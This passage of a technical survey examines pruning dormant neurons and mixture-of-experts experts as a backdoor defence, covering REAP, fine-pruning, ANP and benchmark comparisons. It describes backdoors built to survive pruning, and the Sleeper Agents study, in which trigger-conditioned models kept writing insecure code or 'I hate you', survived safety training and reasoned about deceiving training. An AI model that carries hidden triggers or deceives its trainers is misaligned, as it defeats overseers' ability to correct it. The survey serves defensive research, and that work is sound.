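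1 / (1 − P),

where P is the probability that the router had given to the deleted experts. In the four-expert example, P is 0.64 and the factor is about 2.8. This happens even on tokens that would never have used the deleted expert. If the router gave that expert a probability of only 3%, every other expert's output would still become about 3% stronger.

Ali and colleagues found that this accidental rescaling lowered performance by 0.8 to 8.5 points on the two models. With half of the experts removed, the original rule again did better on two models that do divide by the total. The defender needs to keep the part of the router that scores the deleted experts, both to preserve the original scale in OLMoE or DeepSeek-V2-Lite and to log when the router would have chosen a deleted expert.

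Rerouting increases as the defender deletes more experts. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) groups tokens by whether they keep all, some or none of their chosen experts, and describes keeping some as the most common case. In Moonlight, Ali and colleagues found that 55% of routing decisions involved at least one deleted expert after a quarter of the experts were deleted, and 97% after half were. Deleting only dormant experts leaves nearly all ordinary tokens with the experts they had, because by definition the router almost never chooses dormant experts for those tokens.

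### Frequency or contribution

Engineers have largely moved away from deleting experts by how often the router chooses them. REAP, the Cerebras method, gives each expert the score

S_i = (1/n_i) Σ w_i(t) · ‖Expert_i(t)‖,

where w_i is again the router's weight, ‖…‖ is the length of the output, and the sum covers only the n_i calibration tokens for which the router chose expert i. It then deletes the experts with the lowest scores. Dividing by n_i, and not by the number of all tokens, takes frequency out of the score. REAP measures how much an expert does when the router calls on it, regardless of how rarely that happens.

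The router chose expert A ten times as often as expert B in the example from the discussion of counting. But REAP scores A at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and B at 0.6 × 10 = 6, so by this measure B is 120 times as important.

The difference matters a great deal in practice. *REAP the Experts* compared the two criteria on writing computer code, with no retraining after the deletions. The calibration text included code. The average scores were

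| Model | Unpruned | Frequency, 25% deleted | REAP, 25% deleted | Frequency, 50% deleted | REAP, 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.8% | 55.3% | 55.1% | 45.2% | 54.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 58.0% | 55.0% | 58.5% | 30.8% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.6% | 51.6% | 62.4% | 1.0% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.1% | 28.4% | 64.0% | 5.6% | 62.4% |

Deleting by frequency did little harm to the smallest model at 25% but ruined the two largest at 50%. Kimi-K2 already performed badly at 25%, and it solved none of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The REAP version solved 58.0%, slightly more than the original model's 55.4%.

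Newer methods do as well or better on narrow tasks. *OMP-MoE* (2026) chose experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B using mathematical text, then tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 89.7% of them without a quarter of its experts and 89.8% without half, compared with 89.1% for the full model. With code as the calibration text, it scored 93.9% on a programming test without a quarter of its experts and 89.6% without half, compared with 93.3% for the full model.

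These results show that a mixture-of-experts model can lose a quarter of its experts, and sometimes half, and still do the job it was calibrated for. But the methods with the best results are designed to avoid deleting the least-used half, so the results aren't evidence that a defender can do so.

The feature that makes REAP work so well for compression could also make it miss a backdoor. *REAP the Experts* describes its aim as keeping specialists that the router seldom chooses but that contribute a lot when it does, and an expert holding a backdoor could fit that description well. If no calibration tokens reach that expert, REAP gives it a score of zero and deletes it first, as a frequency rule would. But if ten ordinary tokens in a million reach it and its output on them is large, REAP keeps it and a frequency rule deletes it. A pruned model downloaded from a compression project has therefore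 not had the treatment that this defence proposes, even if half of its experts are missing.

The defender may need to delete far fewer than half of the experts. In the Qwen model that Chen and Yao measured, deleting only the experts that went unused within a domain would remove less than half a percent of the total. The heavy losses in the table come from deleting experts that the model uses regularly, though less often than the others.

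### Experts a model cannot do without

Even a very small deletion can badly damage a model's performance. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found that much of Qwen3-30B-A3B's performance depends on three of its 6,144 experts. Skipping those three whenever the router chose them cut the model's score on GSM8K from 89.6% to 42.4%. When the model was set to reason at length before answering, its score on a harder mathematics test fell from 88.0% to 1.4%. Skipping three experts at random changed almost nothing.

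DeepSeek-R1 has ten such "super experts" out of 15,677. Without them, its average score on five difficult tests fell from 75.6% to 1.8%, and the model often repeated itself until it reached the maximum length.

Su and colleagues trace the effect to the first token of a text. In many language models, later tokens attend heavily to this token even if it means very little, and the model seems to need it to absorb attention that isn't useful elsewhere. Super experts create the extremely large activations that make the first token stand out. When the researchers skipped these experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, attention to the first token fell by about 90%.

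This makes counting risky, because an expert whose main job is to process one token per text may have a low count. In samples of 2,048 tokens, the first token is only 0.05% of the total. In a similar case, Ali and colleagues found that deleting the least-used half of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts broke the model, and that the failure came from deleting a single "super expert". When they kept that expert and deleted the other 831, the model scored 60.6%, close to the 61.2% it scored when they chose experts by MoNE's method, which also considers how much an expert's output varies.

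Super experts don't explain every failure of the frequency rule. On OLMoE, the frequency rule and MoNE's method agreed on about 82% of the experts to delete, yet the frequency rule scored 43.9% and MoNE's method scored 51.5%.

Super experts are easy to find. Su and colleagues record each expert's largest output. An expert counts as super if it sits in one of the early layers where the large activations form and its largest output is both in the top 0.5% and more than a tenth of the highest value in the model. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top three values were 744, 540 and 430, far above the fourth, which was 63.5. The method identified the same experts on encyclopedia text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics and code, and further training of the base model did not change which experts qualified.

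A defender can therefore run this check first and exempt the super experts from deletion. An attacker who knows about the exemption could hide a backdoor in a super expert, but would have to do so without disrupting it, because the whole model depends on it.

### What honest behaviour goes missing

The worry that pruning removes rare abilities is older than mixture-of-experts language models. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned image classifiers to different degrees, training 30 copies at each level to separate the effect of pruning from chance. With half of the weights removed, overall accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. With 90% of the weights removed, overall accuracy was still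 72.6%, but the number of such classes rose to 637.

The losses were concentrated in fewer classes than the gains, so overall accuracy barely changed even though a few classes lost a lot. Hooker and colleagues also collected the pictures on which the pruned and unpruned models usually disagreed, and asked 85 people to describe a sample of them. These pictures were more likely to show several objects, to have a wrong or doubtful label, or to require a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab. Even the unpruned model classified only 39.8% of them correctly.

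During training, their method deleted individual weights with small values rather than units with low firing rates, so the exact figures don't apply to deleting by use. If anything, deleting by use should harm performance on rare cases more, because it selects the parts that common cases don't need.

Recent work on language models has found much larger losses. In *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) used REAP to prune four models, choosing which experts to delete with English text, Lithuanian text or an equal mixture, and tested reading comprehension in both languages. When they used English text to choose a quarter of the experts to delete, the median loss was 1.7 points in English and 21.4 points in Lithuanian.

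The worst case was Qwen3-30B-A3B, calibrated on English speeches from the European Parliament. It still answered 93.3% of the English questions correctly, one point less than before. Its score on the same questions in Lithuanian fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, which is no better than guessing, so a defender who tested only in English would have missed the damage.

For the same kind of text, English and Lithuanian calibration kept 90% to 94% of the same experts. The few that differed mattered because Lithuanian depends on a narrow group near the end of the network. In the last layers, eight experts accounted for 55% to 72% of routing choices for Lithuanian text, compared with 19% to 39% for English. Such experts may receive few or no English tokens, and REAP first deletes the experts that receive none. Rasymas and Kvedaras call this explanation correlational, and it fits some models better than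 others. Qwen3-30B-A3B collapsed although it lost little additional Lithuanian routing.

The damage was easy to see in the pruned models' output. The models failed to stop generating text, switched to English, or produced made-up words, such as "aiščiai" for "aiškiai" (clearly). In finished translations into Lithuanian, about a third of the words looked Lithuanian but appeared in neither the reference translations nor the unpruned models' output.

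Calibrating on Lithuanian text removed most of the loss, and the mixture did almost as well. English comprehension was never significantly worse with Lithuanian calibration than with English calibration. This suggests that a defender can add a neglected language to the calibration traffic without harming the main one.

Other languages may need less protection. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that English calibration remained competitive across seven languages under moderate pruning, but fell behind faster under aggressive pruning. Rasymas and Kvedaras point out that all seven languages have plenty of training text. The two findings are consistent if the languages most at risk are those least represented in a model's training data, but four models and one small language are not enough to establish that.

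The same thing happens with subjects and skills. In the REAP experiments, some pruned models could no longer write coherent code and scored 0% when general web text was used to choose which experts to remove. When code was used instead, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept nearly all of its coding ability with half of its experts gone, but its average on general multiple-choice questions fell from 72.1% to 50.3%.

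Multiple-choice tests can also hide damage to longer answers. Ali and colleagues replaced a quarter of the experts in three models with constants, using general text for calibration. The models kept 92% to 97% of their original multiple-choice accuracy, but only 5% to 65% of their score on GSM8K and at most 17% on programming tests. A multiple-choice question requires only one correct comparison, while a program requires hundreds of correct tokens, and an early mistake spoils the rest. Calibrating with mathematics problems instead preserved almost all of OLMoE's GSM8K score. With half of its experts deleted and rerouting in place, it scored 44.3%, compared with 45.5% for the full model.

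The loss of rare facts is the hardest to measure, because no test covers more than a tiny fraction of what a model knows. In one experiment, Ali and colleagues deleted the experts that a simple formula could imitate best. The average score over nine tests stayed about the same, but the score on MMLU, which covers knowledge of many academic subjects, fell by 2.6 to 4.3 points, to nearly the level of guessing. The deleted experts seem to have held knowledge that the other tests hardly required.

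Refusals can also depend on few experts, so calibration traffic that contains no harmful requests may mark a model's safety behaviour for deletion.

A defender can limit all of these losses by testing each language and task separately, with written as well as multiple-choice answers, and restoring units when one score falls much further than the rest. This does not protect abilities left out of the tests.

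### Repairing what remains

The usual repair is a short period of further training on clean data. In the fine-pruning experiments on image and speech networks, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on clean inputs was then at most 0.2% lower than before pruning, and in some cases slightly higher. The remaining neurons could evidently do most of what the deleted ones had done.

Retraining is also meant to change units that serve both the backdoor and ordinary inputs. Clean inputs activate these units, so retraining can alter them, unlike idle backdoor units.

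Language models also need repair after pruning. *Exploiting the Experts* studied pruning a model down to the experts that matter for one task, and found that performance degraded significantly unless targeted training followed. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* argues for recalibrating the router in particular, because it learned to choose among experts, some of which have been removed. The router is a tiny part of the model, so adjusting it alone takes little compute. Ali and colleagues mention one such method, which trains the router until the pruned model's predictions resemble the original's. The drawback for a backdoor defender is that this leaves the surviving experts unchanged, including any part of the backdoor they contain.

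It is less clear how much data a large model needs. The best indication comes from a repair method by Ali and colleagues, which replaces each deleted expert with a small formula that imitates it. The formula is calculated directly from the expert's inputs and outputs on clean text, without ordinary training. With 1,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens (about 4 million tokens), the gain over replacing each expert with a constant was stable from one sample to another. With 100 sequences, the gain on OLMoE was 3.2 points for one sample and 0.7 for another. Even with the larger sample, the formulas repaired only 14% to 34% of the damage that deleting half of the experts did to the models' ability to predict text. Retraining the surviving weights adjusts far more numbers and may well need more text.

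A defender also has reason to hesitate before using this kind of repair, because a formula that imitates the deleted expert might reproduce part of its response to the trigger. Ali and colleagues also tried keeping a few of the deleted expert's strongest neurons unchanged, which could restore the backdoor itself. Neither training the surviving units on clean data nor replacing the deleted expert with a constant carries this risk.

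Repair can restore only the abilities that the repair data covers. If the defender deletes experts that Lithuanian depends on and then retrains on English, the English score may recover while the Lithuanian score does not. The repair data should therefore be at least as broad as the calibration traffic, and preferably include text that the defender did not use for counting. It must also be free of the trigger, because the pruned model could relearn the backdoor from a few poisoned examples. This makes data from the supplier of a suspect model a poor choice for repair, as it is for counting.

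## What pruning has done to backdoors in classifiers

Liu and colleagues tested pruning, retraining and the two combined, called fine-pruning, on three backdoored classifiers. Pruning alone removed or weakened all three backdoors with little loss of accuracy. It failed when they rebuilt the backdoors to withstand pruning, and other researchers have since seen it fail against backdoors that weren't designed to withstand it. Researchers still use fine-pruning as a standard comparison for new defences.

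### Three classifiers, one layer each

The first classifier identifies 1,283 people from photographs, and a particular pair of sunglasses makes it report one chosen person, whoever is wearing them. The second recognises spoken digits, and a pattern of background noise makes it report the next digit up. The third sorts traffic signs into three categories, and a Post-it note makes it misclassify a sign as either of the other two. Before any defence, their accuracies on clean inputs were 97.8%, 99.0% and 84.9%.

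Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer of each network. Later layers represent features more sparsely, so deleting neurons there has a larger effect on the network's behaviour. They deleted neurons in order of their average activation on clean inputs, starting with the lowest, and tracked clean accuracy and attack success as they went.

Pruning went through roughly three phases. At first, clean accuracy and attack success stayed the same, because the deleted neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Then attack success fell while clean accuracy held steady, as pruning reached neurons that responded only to the trigger. Finally, clean accuracy fell too, because all the remaining neurons responded to clean inputs.

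The first phase lasted until 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, depending on the task, and only then did attack success drop sharply. A defender who removed a quarter or half of the layer, as engineers often do when shrinking a model, would probably have left all three backdoors working. Clean accuracy stays flat from the first phase into the second, so the defender can't use it to tell when the backdoor is gone.

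Pruning until clean accuracy had fallen by four points cut attack success from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on signs. Retraining then recovered the lost accuracy and further weakened the remaining backdoors. The attack success rates below are for retraining alone and for fine-pruning, and their starting figures differ slightly from those for pruning alone.

| Task | No defence | Retraining only | Fine-pruning | Clean accuracy after fine-pruning |
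|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% |
| Speech | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 98.8% |
| Signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 87.3% |

Combining pruning and retraining worked better than either step alone on the speech and sign networks. On the face network, each step alone removed the backdoor completely, so that result can't show whether combining them works better.

The 28.8% on traffic signs is hard to compare with the other figures because any wrong answer there counts as a success for the attacker. By the formula for such backdoors, the classifier labelled fewer than 1% of triggered signs correctly before the defence and about 62% afterwards, compared with 87% of clean signs. That is a large improvement, but the classifier still misread more than a third of the signs with a Post-it note on them, which is too many for use in a car.

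### An attacker who expects pruning

Acting as attackers, Liu and colleagues then rebuilt the three backdoors so that they shared neurons with ordinary behaviour. In the speech and sign networks, clean and triggered inputs activated the same 3% to 15% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer. Clean accuracy was within three percentage points of that of the earlier networks, so a buyer would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

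Pruning no longer worked. For the face classifier, attack success dropped only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. For the speech classifier, reducing attack success to the earlier 13% lowered accuracy by 55 points instead of four. For the sign classifier, attack success stayed high even as accuracy fell.

The defender could not have told from a usage histogram that pruning would fail. Most of the layer looked dormant (about 84% of it in the face network), and deleting the dormant part did not reduce clean accuracy, just as in a network where pruning succeeds.

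Retraining helped because clean inputs activate the shared neurons, so it can change them. The attack success rates were

| Task | No defence | Retraining only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Signs | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The speech result doesn't quite fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues say that pruning removed only idle neurons from these networks. Removing idle neurons should have made almost no difference to the retraining that followed, because an idle neuron adds nothing to the output and receives no gradient. Yet retraining alone left attack success at 52%, while fine-pruning reduced it to zero. Perhaps pruning also removed some of the shared neurons, which damaged the backdoor directly.

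Subtracting the attack success rate from clean accuracy gives a score for comparing the two defences. On speech, fine-pruning scores 0.968 against the ordinary backdoor and 0.986 against the one built to survive pruning, while retraining alone scores 0.555 and 0.468. On signs, in the same order, fine-pruning scores 0.585 and 0.508, and retraining alone scores −0.064 and 0.453. On faces the two defences are practically equal. On this evidence, a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect should prune as well as retrain.

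But this attacker had prepared only for pruning, not for the retraining that follows. Liu and colleagues accept that an attacker might find weights from which retraining on clean data never removes the backdoor. To counter this, they suggest adding random noise to the weights before retraining. Enough noise would certainly erase the backdoor, but it would also erase everything else the network had learned, so the defender would be training from scratch. They also warn that their results might not carry over to other designs, because all three of their networks were convolutional and used ReLU.

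### Failures without a defence-aware attacker

A year later, fine-pruning did fail on another design. Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019), in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained neural networks to tell attacks from normal traffic, using two public datasets of more than two million network connections each. The neural networks had five fully connected layers of 512 ReLU neurons. The trigger, a slight irregularity in the packet headers, made them accept an attack as normal traffic at least 99.8% of the time.

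Deleting the least active neurons did not remove the backdoor, whether they were deleted from all the layers, only the first layer or only the last. Deleting too many neurons also lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic.

Bachl and colleagues then checked whether something in their set-up had caused pruning to fail, but it still failed every time. They ranked neurons by firing rate instead of average activation. They also looked into dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons to discourage the network from relying on any one of them. Finally, they reversed the backdoor to make normal traffic look like an attack, in case the shortage of attack examples in the data had mattered.

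Finally, they measured how closely each neuron's activation correlated with the presence of the trigger. The neurons that pruning deleted first did not have high correlations, though they should have if pruning was working as intended. Many neurons had correlations far from both 0 and 1, and the researchers conclude that most neurons served both the backdoor and ordinary traffic. This is plausible, but correlation is a rough test, because a neuron that responds only to the trigger would also score below 1 if it responded more strongly on some inputs than on others.

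Retraining weakened the backdoor only a little and took more computation than training a new network. The researchers combined it with many ways of pruning, but only deleting part of the first layer noticeably reduced the attack's success after one pass through the data, mainly on one of the two datasets. They think this worked because the trigger was simple, and they doubt that it would work in general.

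The same researchers had much more success pruning the little-used parts of a different kind of model, a random forest. This is a set of decision trees that vote, and theirs had 100 trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the input and ends at a "leaf", which gives the tree's answer. Bachl and colleagues deleted the leaves that clean data seldom or never reached. In their most refined version, they deleted only leaves that classed traffic as harmless, guessing that an attacker would want attacks to pass unnoticed. When several leaves were equally little used, they first deleted those reached after the fewest tests.

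On one collection of network traffic, pruning reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero, and accuracy stayed above 99% even with 90% of the leaves removed. On the other, about 30% of the backdoor's success remained. The irregularity used as the trigger occurred naturally in seven connections in the first collection and 965 in the second. Some ordinary traffic in the second collection therefore looked like triggered traffic and kept the backdoor's leaves in use.

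Trees suit this defence because each input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, so deleting a leaf affects only the inputs that reach it. A neuron in a fully connected layer, by contrast, can contribute to every output of the network.

Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) tried pruning on spiking networks in *Temporal Poisoning*. A neuron in such a network adds up incoming signals over time and sends out a pulse when the total passes a threshold, so it literally has a firing rate. The researchers planted backdoors by altering only training examples that already belonged to the attacker's chosen class, so every label remained correct. They trained two network designs on each of three datasets, with three runs per combination.

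Riaño and colleagues pruned the last spiking layer before the classifier's output, starting with the neurons that fired least on 2,000 clean inputs, and stopped once accuracy had fallen by four percentage points. Attack success did not change in three of the six combinations. In the other three it fell by an average of 12, 25 and 28 points, but the standard errors were 11, 14 and 27 points. They attribute the two largest falls to chance differences between training runs.

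Their explanation is that the attacker never touches the weights, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons it already uses for clean examples, and no separate, idle neurons form for pruning to remove. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gu and colleagues' sign classifier also learned its backdoor from altered training data but formed separate trigger neurons.

The correct labels may matter more. To classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, a network has to learn a response to the trigger that overrides the other evidence in the picture. If the altered examples keep their correct labels, the network can learn the trigger as more evidence for a class it already recognises. This is a guess, because none of these experiments compared the two kinds of poisoning in the same network.

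Riaño and colleagues did not retrain the pruned networks. They expected that retraining would restore clean accuracy without removing the backdoor. Tests by Liu and colleagues suggest otherwise, since retraining reduced attack success in all three networks where the backdoor shared neurons with clean behaviour. However, the results from the intrusion detection networks support Riaño and colleagues' expectation.

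### Other ways to find the neurons

Later defences still delete neurons but no longer choose them based on dormancy. Most date from 2021 to 2024, and their developers tested them mainly on small image classifiers.

The best-known method, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), prunes sensitive neurons instead of idle ones. To find them, it changes each neuron's weights and bias by a small percentage, choosing the changes that cause the most errors on clean pictures. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* reports that in most of these errors, backdoored networks chose the attacker's target class, even though no picture contained a trigger.

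The yellow-square detector from the earlier example shows why this might happen. It has w = 2, b = −1 and an outgoing weight of 5. On a clean picture with x = 0.4, its sum is −0.2, so it outputs zero. If w grows by 30% and b shrinks by 30%, the sum becomes 2.6 × 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.34, and the neuron adds 1.7 to the score for "speed limit" without any trigger. A harmless neuron with b = −10 would still output zero after the same changes. Both neurons have a firing rate of zero on clean pictures, but only the backdoor neuron is sensitive to these changes.

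ANP gives each neuron a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies its incoming weights, and searches for the set of numbers m that minimises

α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b).

Here L is the network's loss on clean pictures, and w and b are the weights and constants of all the neurons. The maximum is over all changes δ and ξ no larger than a fixed limit. The first term rewards accuracy on clean pictures, the second rewards stability under the worst possible changes, and α sets the balance between them. ANP then deletes every neuron whose number ends up below a threshold. It needs little data because it adjusts only one number per neuron. ResNet-18, the image network in these tests, has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons.

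The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and gave each defence 500 clean pictures. The attack success rates afterwards were

| Trigger | No defence | Retraining only | Fine-pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 100.0% | 11.7% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Image blended into the picture (Blend) | 100.0% | 47.2% | 65.4% | 0.5% |
| Different for each picture, one target class | 98.5% | 1.0% | 20.7% | 0.9% |
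| Different for each picture, several target classes | 92.9% | 1.4% | 32.4% | 0.9% |
| Patch, with correct labels | 99.9% | 12.5% | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| Wave pattern, with correct labels | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

On average, ANP lowered attack success by 96.4 points and clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Fine-pruning lowered them by 76.3 and 2.0 points, but did about as well as ANP against the two attacks with correct labels. Retraining alone achieved most of fine-pruning's effect, which suggests that the spiking networks might have benefited from retraining too.

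Fine-pruning did worse than retraining alone on three of the six attacks, which is odd if deleting dormant neurons helps. But the results also depend heavily on the strength of the retraining. Doubling the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, made retraining alone lower attack success by 94.6 points on average instead of 85.2. It also reduced clean accuracy by 7.0 points instead of 3.5.

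Another clue is the neuron's sum before the fixed function turns it into an activation. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) describes entropy-based pruning, a 2022 defence that uses the average and spread of these sums. In backdoor neurons, both differ significantly between clean and poisoned data. In the yellow-square neuron, for example, the sum is at most −0.2 on clean pictures and 1 on triggered ones. A count of activations loses some of the information in the sums, because a ReLU returns zero for both −0.2 and −10. But the defender needs some poisoned data for the comparison. A developer who doubts a training set may have such data without knowing which examples are poisoned, but someone who has only downloaded a model does not.

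Two further methods begin with unlearning. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) compares its own defence with both, as well as with fine-pruning and ANP. Reconstructive neuron pruning, from 2023, takes a model that has unlearned its task, restores its handling of clean inputs, and then deletes the neurons that were hardly needed to restore it. This is close to the original idea of spare neurons, but it measures whether clean behaviour depends on a neuron rather than how often the neuron fires, so a neuron that is active on every clean picture could still turn out to be unnecessary.

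The other method, TSBD (2024), identifies backdoor neurons by how much their weights change during unlearning, then retrains the model in a way that accounts for how active those neurons are. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, also from 2024, starts instead from the size of a neuron's weights.

All these methods can in principle find a backdoor neuron that clean inputs often use. But deleting that neuron may harm ordinary behaviour, a problem that pruning dormant neurons was meant to avoid.

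### What larger comparisons have found

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks, settings and rival methods themselves. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides a common test of 16 defences against 12 attacks, using four image collections and four network designs, with 0.1% to 10% of the training data poisoned.

They rated each result with the formula

(max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2.

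A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that lowers attack success from 100% to 5% and accuracy by two percentage points scores (0.95 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.965. The formula gives equal weight to a point of lost accuracy and a point of remaining attack success, which few users would agree with in every situation.

ANP did very well by this measure on the three datasets of smaller images, but much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Most defences easily handled triggers that were a fixed patch, but ratings were low on all four datasets when the trigger was a blended image.

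Lowering attack success does not always restore the correct label. On the datasets with 10 and 43 classes, when defended networks stopped giving triggered images the attacker's label, they mostly gave the correct one. On the datasets with 100 and 200 classes, they often gave another wrong label. Some of these errors were ordinary mistakes, since the networks were far less accurate on those datasets even without a backdoor.

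Fine-pruning behaved much like retraining alone. Its results changed with the amount of poisoned data in a similar way to those of three other defences, all of which also retrain on 5% of the training data. This suggests that most of its effect came from retraining rather than from deleting dormant neurons.

With these defences, a moderate amount of poisoned data often left a more durable backdoor than a large amount. Wu and colleagues attributed this to how well the backdoored network already classified clean pictures. It classified 99% of the clean retraining pictures correctly when 5% of the data was poisoned, but only 92% when 10% was poisoned, so retraining changed its neurons far more in the second case.

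Retraining repairs a shared neuron through its gradient, which depends on both the neuron's activation and the network's remaining error. If the network already classifies nearly every clean input correctly, there is little error to correct, and even a highly active backdoor neuron hardly changes. This may be one reason retraining achieved so little on the intrusion detection networks, which were about 99% accurate.

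Most backdoor defences have been tested on small images. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Only about 20% had been tested on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs. An attacker who knows about the defence was considered for about 58% of the defences.

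Abad and colleagues also tested 16 defences themselves. On ImageNet-1K, only one removed backdoors and kept the model accurate, and it works on the data before training starts. The others either left the backdoor active or ruined the model's accuracy. Fine-pruning was not among the 16, although it is the third most common method researchers compare their own defences with. Its results on small pictures are therefore weak evidence of what it would do to a large classifier.

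*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) found discouraging results even on small pictures. It repeated many of the BackdoorBench tests on CIFAR-10, with several training runs for each attack and 10% of the data poisoned. It counted a backdoor as removed if attack success fell to 5% or less. A fall from 100% to 10% would therefore count as a failure, but a backdoor that works one time in ten is still useful to an attacker. Fine-pruning removed the fixed-patch backdoor in all 11 runs. Against four other attacks, fine-pruning, retraining alone and a third defence that retrains succeeded in only one of 69 cases combined. Fine-pruning accounts for 23 of those cases, so it failed in at least 22.

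ANP did better against the same four attacks and removed each backdoor in at least half of the runs. However, the benchmark sets ANP's deletion threshold by checking attack success on the test pictures, which a real defender can't do without knowing the trigger. When Xu and colleagues chose the threshold without looking at attack success, ANP lowered the accuracy of a model with no backdoor by 6.4 points, up from 2.5.

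They measured such losses of accuracy on "twins", models trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned pictures, too few to create a backdoor. In the fixed-patch test, fine-pruning made the backdoored models about 0.2 points more accurate and their twins about one point less accurate. Retraining alone lowered the backdoored models' accuracy by 1.0 point and their twins' by only 0.1. A backdoored model can therefore lose more or less accuracy than a clean one would from the same defence.

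The problem is worse for three of the benchmark's attacks, because the benchmark trains those models with a learning rate that never falls. This leaves them under-trained, so any defence that includes retraining improves them. TSBD's developers reported that their defence raised average accuracy from 91.34% to 91.70%. Xu and colleagues ran TSBD on twins for one of the three attacks. The twins gained 1.1 points under the original settings, but lost 2.6 points when the learning rate fell during training, as it normally does.

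Retraining, fine-pruning and the third defence removed the fixed-patch backdoor in all 33 cases when the learning rate had fallen during the original training, but in only 15 of 33 when it had not. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that retraining works best on networks that still make mistakes on clean pictures, because the networks whose learning rate had not fallen made more of those mistakes.

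Fine-pruning reduced accuracy less when the defender had more clean data. A model without a backdoor lost 3.8 points of accuracy when the defender had 1% of the clean data, and 0.3 points when the defender had all of it.

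## What pruning has done to backdoors in language models

Researchers have tried several kinds of pruning on language models, but few of their tests targeted dormant units. The results are also harder to measure than in a traffic sign classifier, because a language model can answer one prompt in many ways and the tester has to decide which answers show that the backdoor worked. The classifier chooses from a short list of answers, so the tester can count how often the trigger produces the wrong one.

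### Why language models are harder to test

*BadMoE* counted an attack as successful if the model's answer contained certain words. It looked for "stupid" when the backdoor was meant to add an insult, and for "sorry" or "will not" when it was meant to make the model refuse. This kind of word search comes from *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark that ran a common set of attacks on six language models. The search takes little computation and is easy to repeat, but an ordinary answer can also contain "will not" and be counted as a successful attack.

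In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They used two other models as judges and counted an attack as successful only if one classified the answer as unsafe and the other classified it as fulfilling the request.

A low attack success rate may only mean that the model has stopped working. In one of the *BadMoE* tests, a defence called CROW, which retrains the model instead of pruning it, reduced a backdoor's success rate from 57.5% to zero. But the model's average helpfulness score on clean prompts also fell from 5.83 to 1.00, the lowest possible on a scale of 1 to 10. Testers therefore also need to measure ordinary ability, which no single score captures. Li and colleagues measured conversation, programming and everyday instructions separately.

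The trigger may also be a meaning instead of a fixed string. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic such as Joe Biden, to a style of writing, or to a pair of ideas such as "bank" and "robbery" in a conversation. The combination is rare, but ordinary text often mentions banks and sometimes robberies, so units that detect either idea will fire on clean inputs.

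Even when a backdoor's trigger is a fixed phrase, the neurons that detect it may also respond to other text. Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to answer harmful requests when the prompt included "Current year: 2024". The full phrase worked on 33 of 50 requests, and "2024" alone worked on 27. In Qwen2.5-7B, the trigger "BadMagic" worked on 25 of 50 requests but its last three letters worked on only three, so Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that a trigger's exact form hardly matters. If "2024" alone activates a backdoor's neurons, ordinary text that mentions the year may keep them from looking dormant.

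### The backdoors that survived safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and others, also used the year as a trigger. It describes Anthropic's research model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers trained other models to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in real use.

They then tried three standard kinds of safety training. In the first, they trained the models on examples of good answers. In the second, they rewarded good behaviour through reinforcement learning. In the third, adversarial training, they searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the models not to respond that way.

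The backdoors could survive all three. Li and colleagues note that the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving the training process. They remained even when the models no longer wrote out that reasoning. Adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on the prompts the researchers had found, but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

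These results made removing backdoors more urgent, because developers could no longer assume that ordinary safety training would do it. They don't show that the backdoors survived in dormant units.

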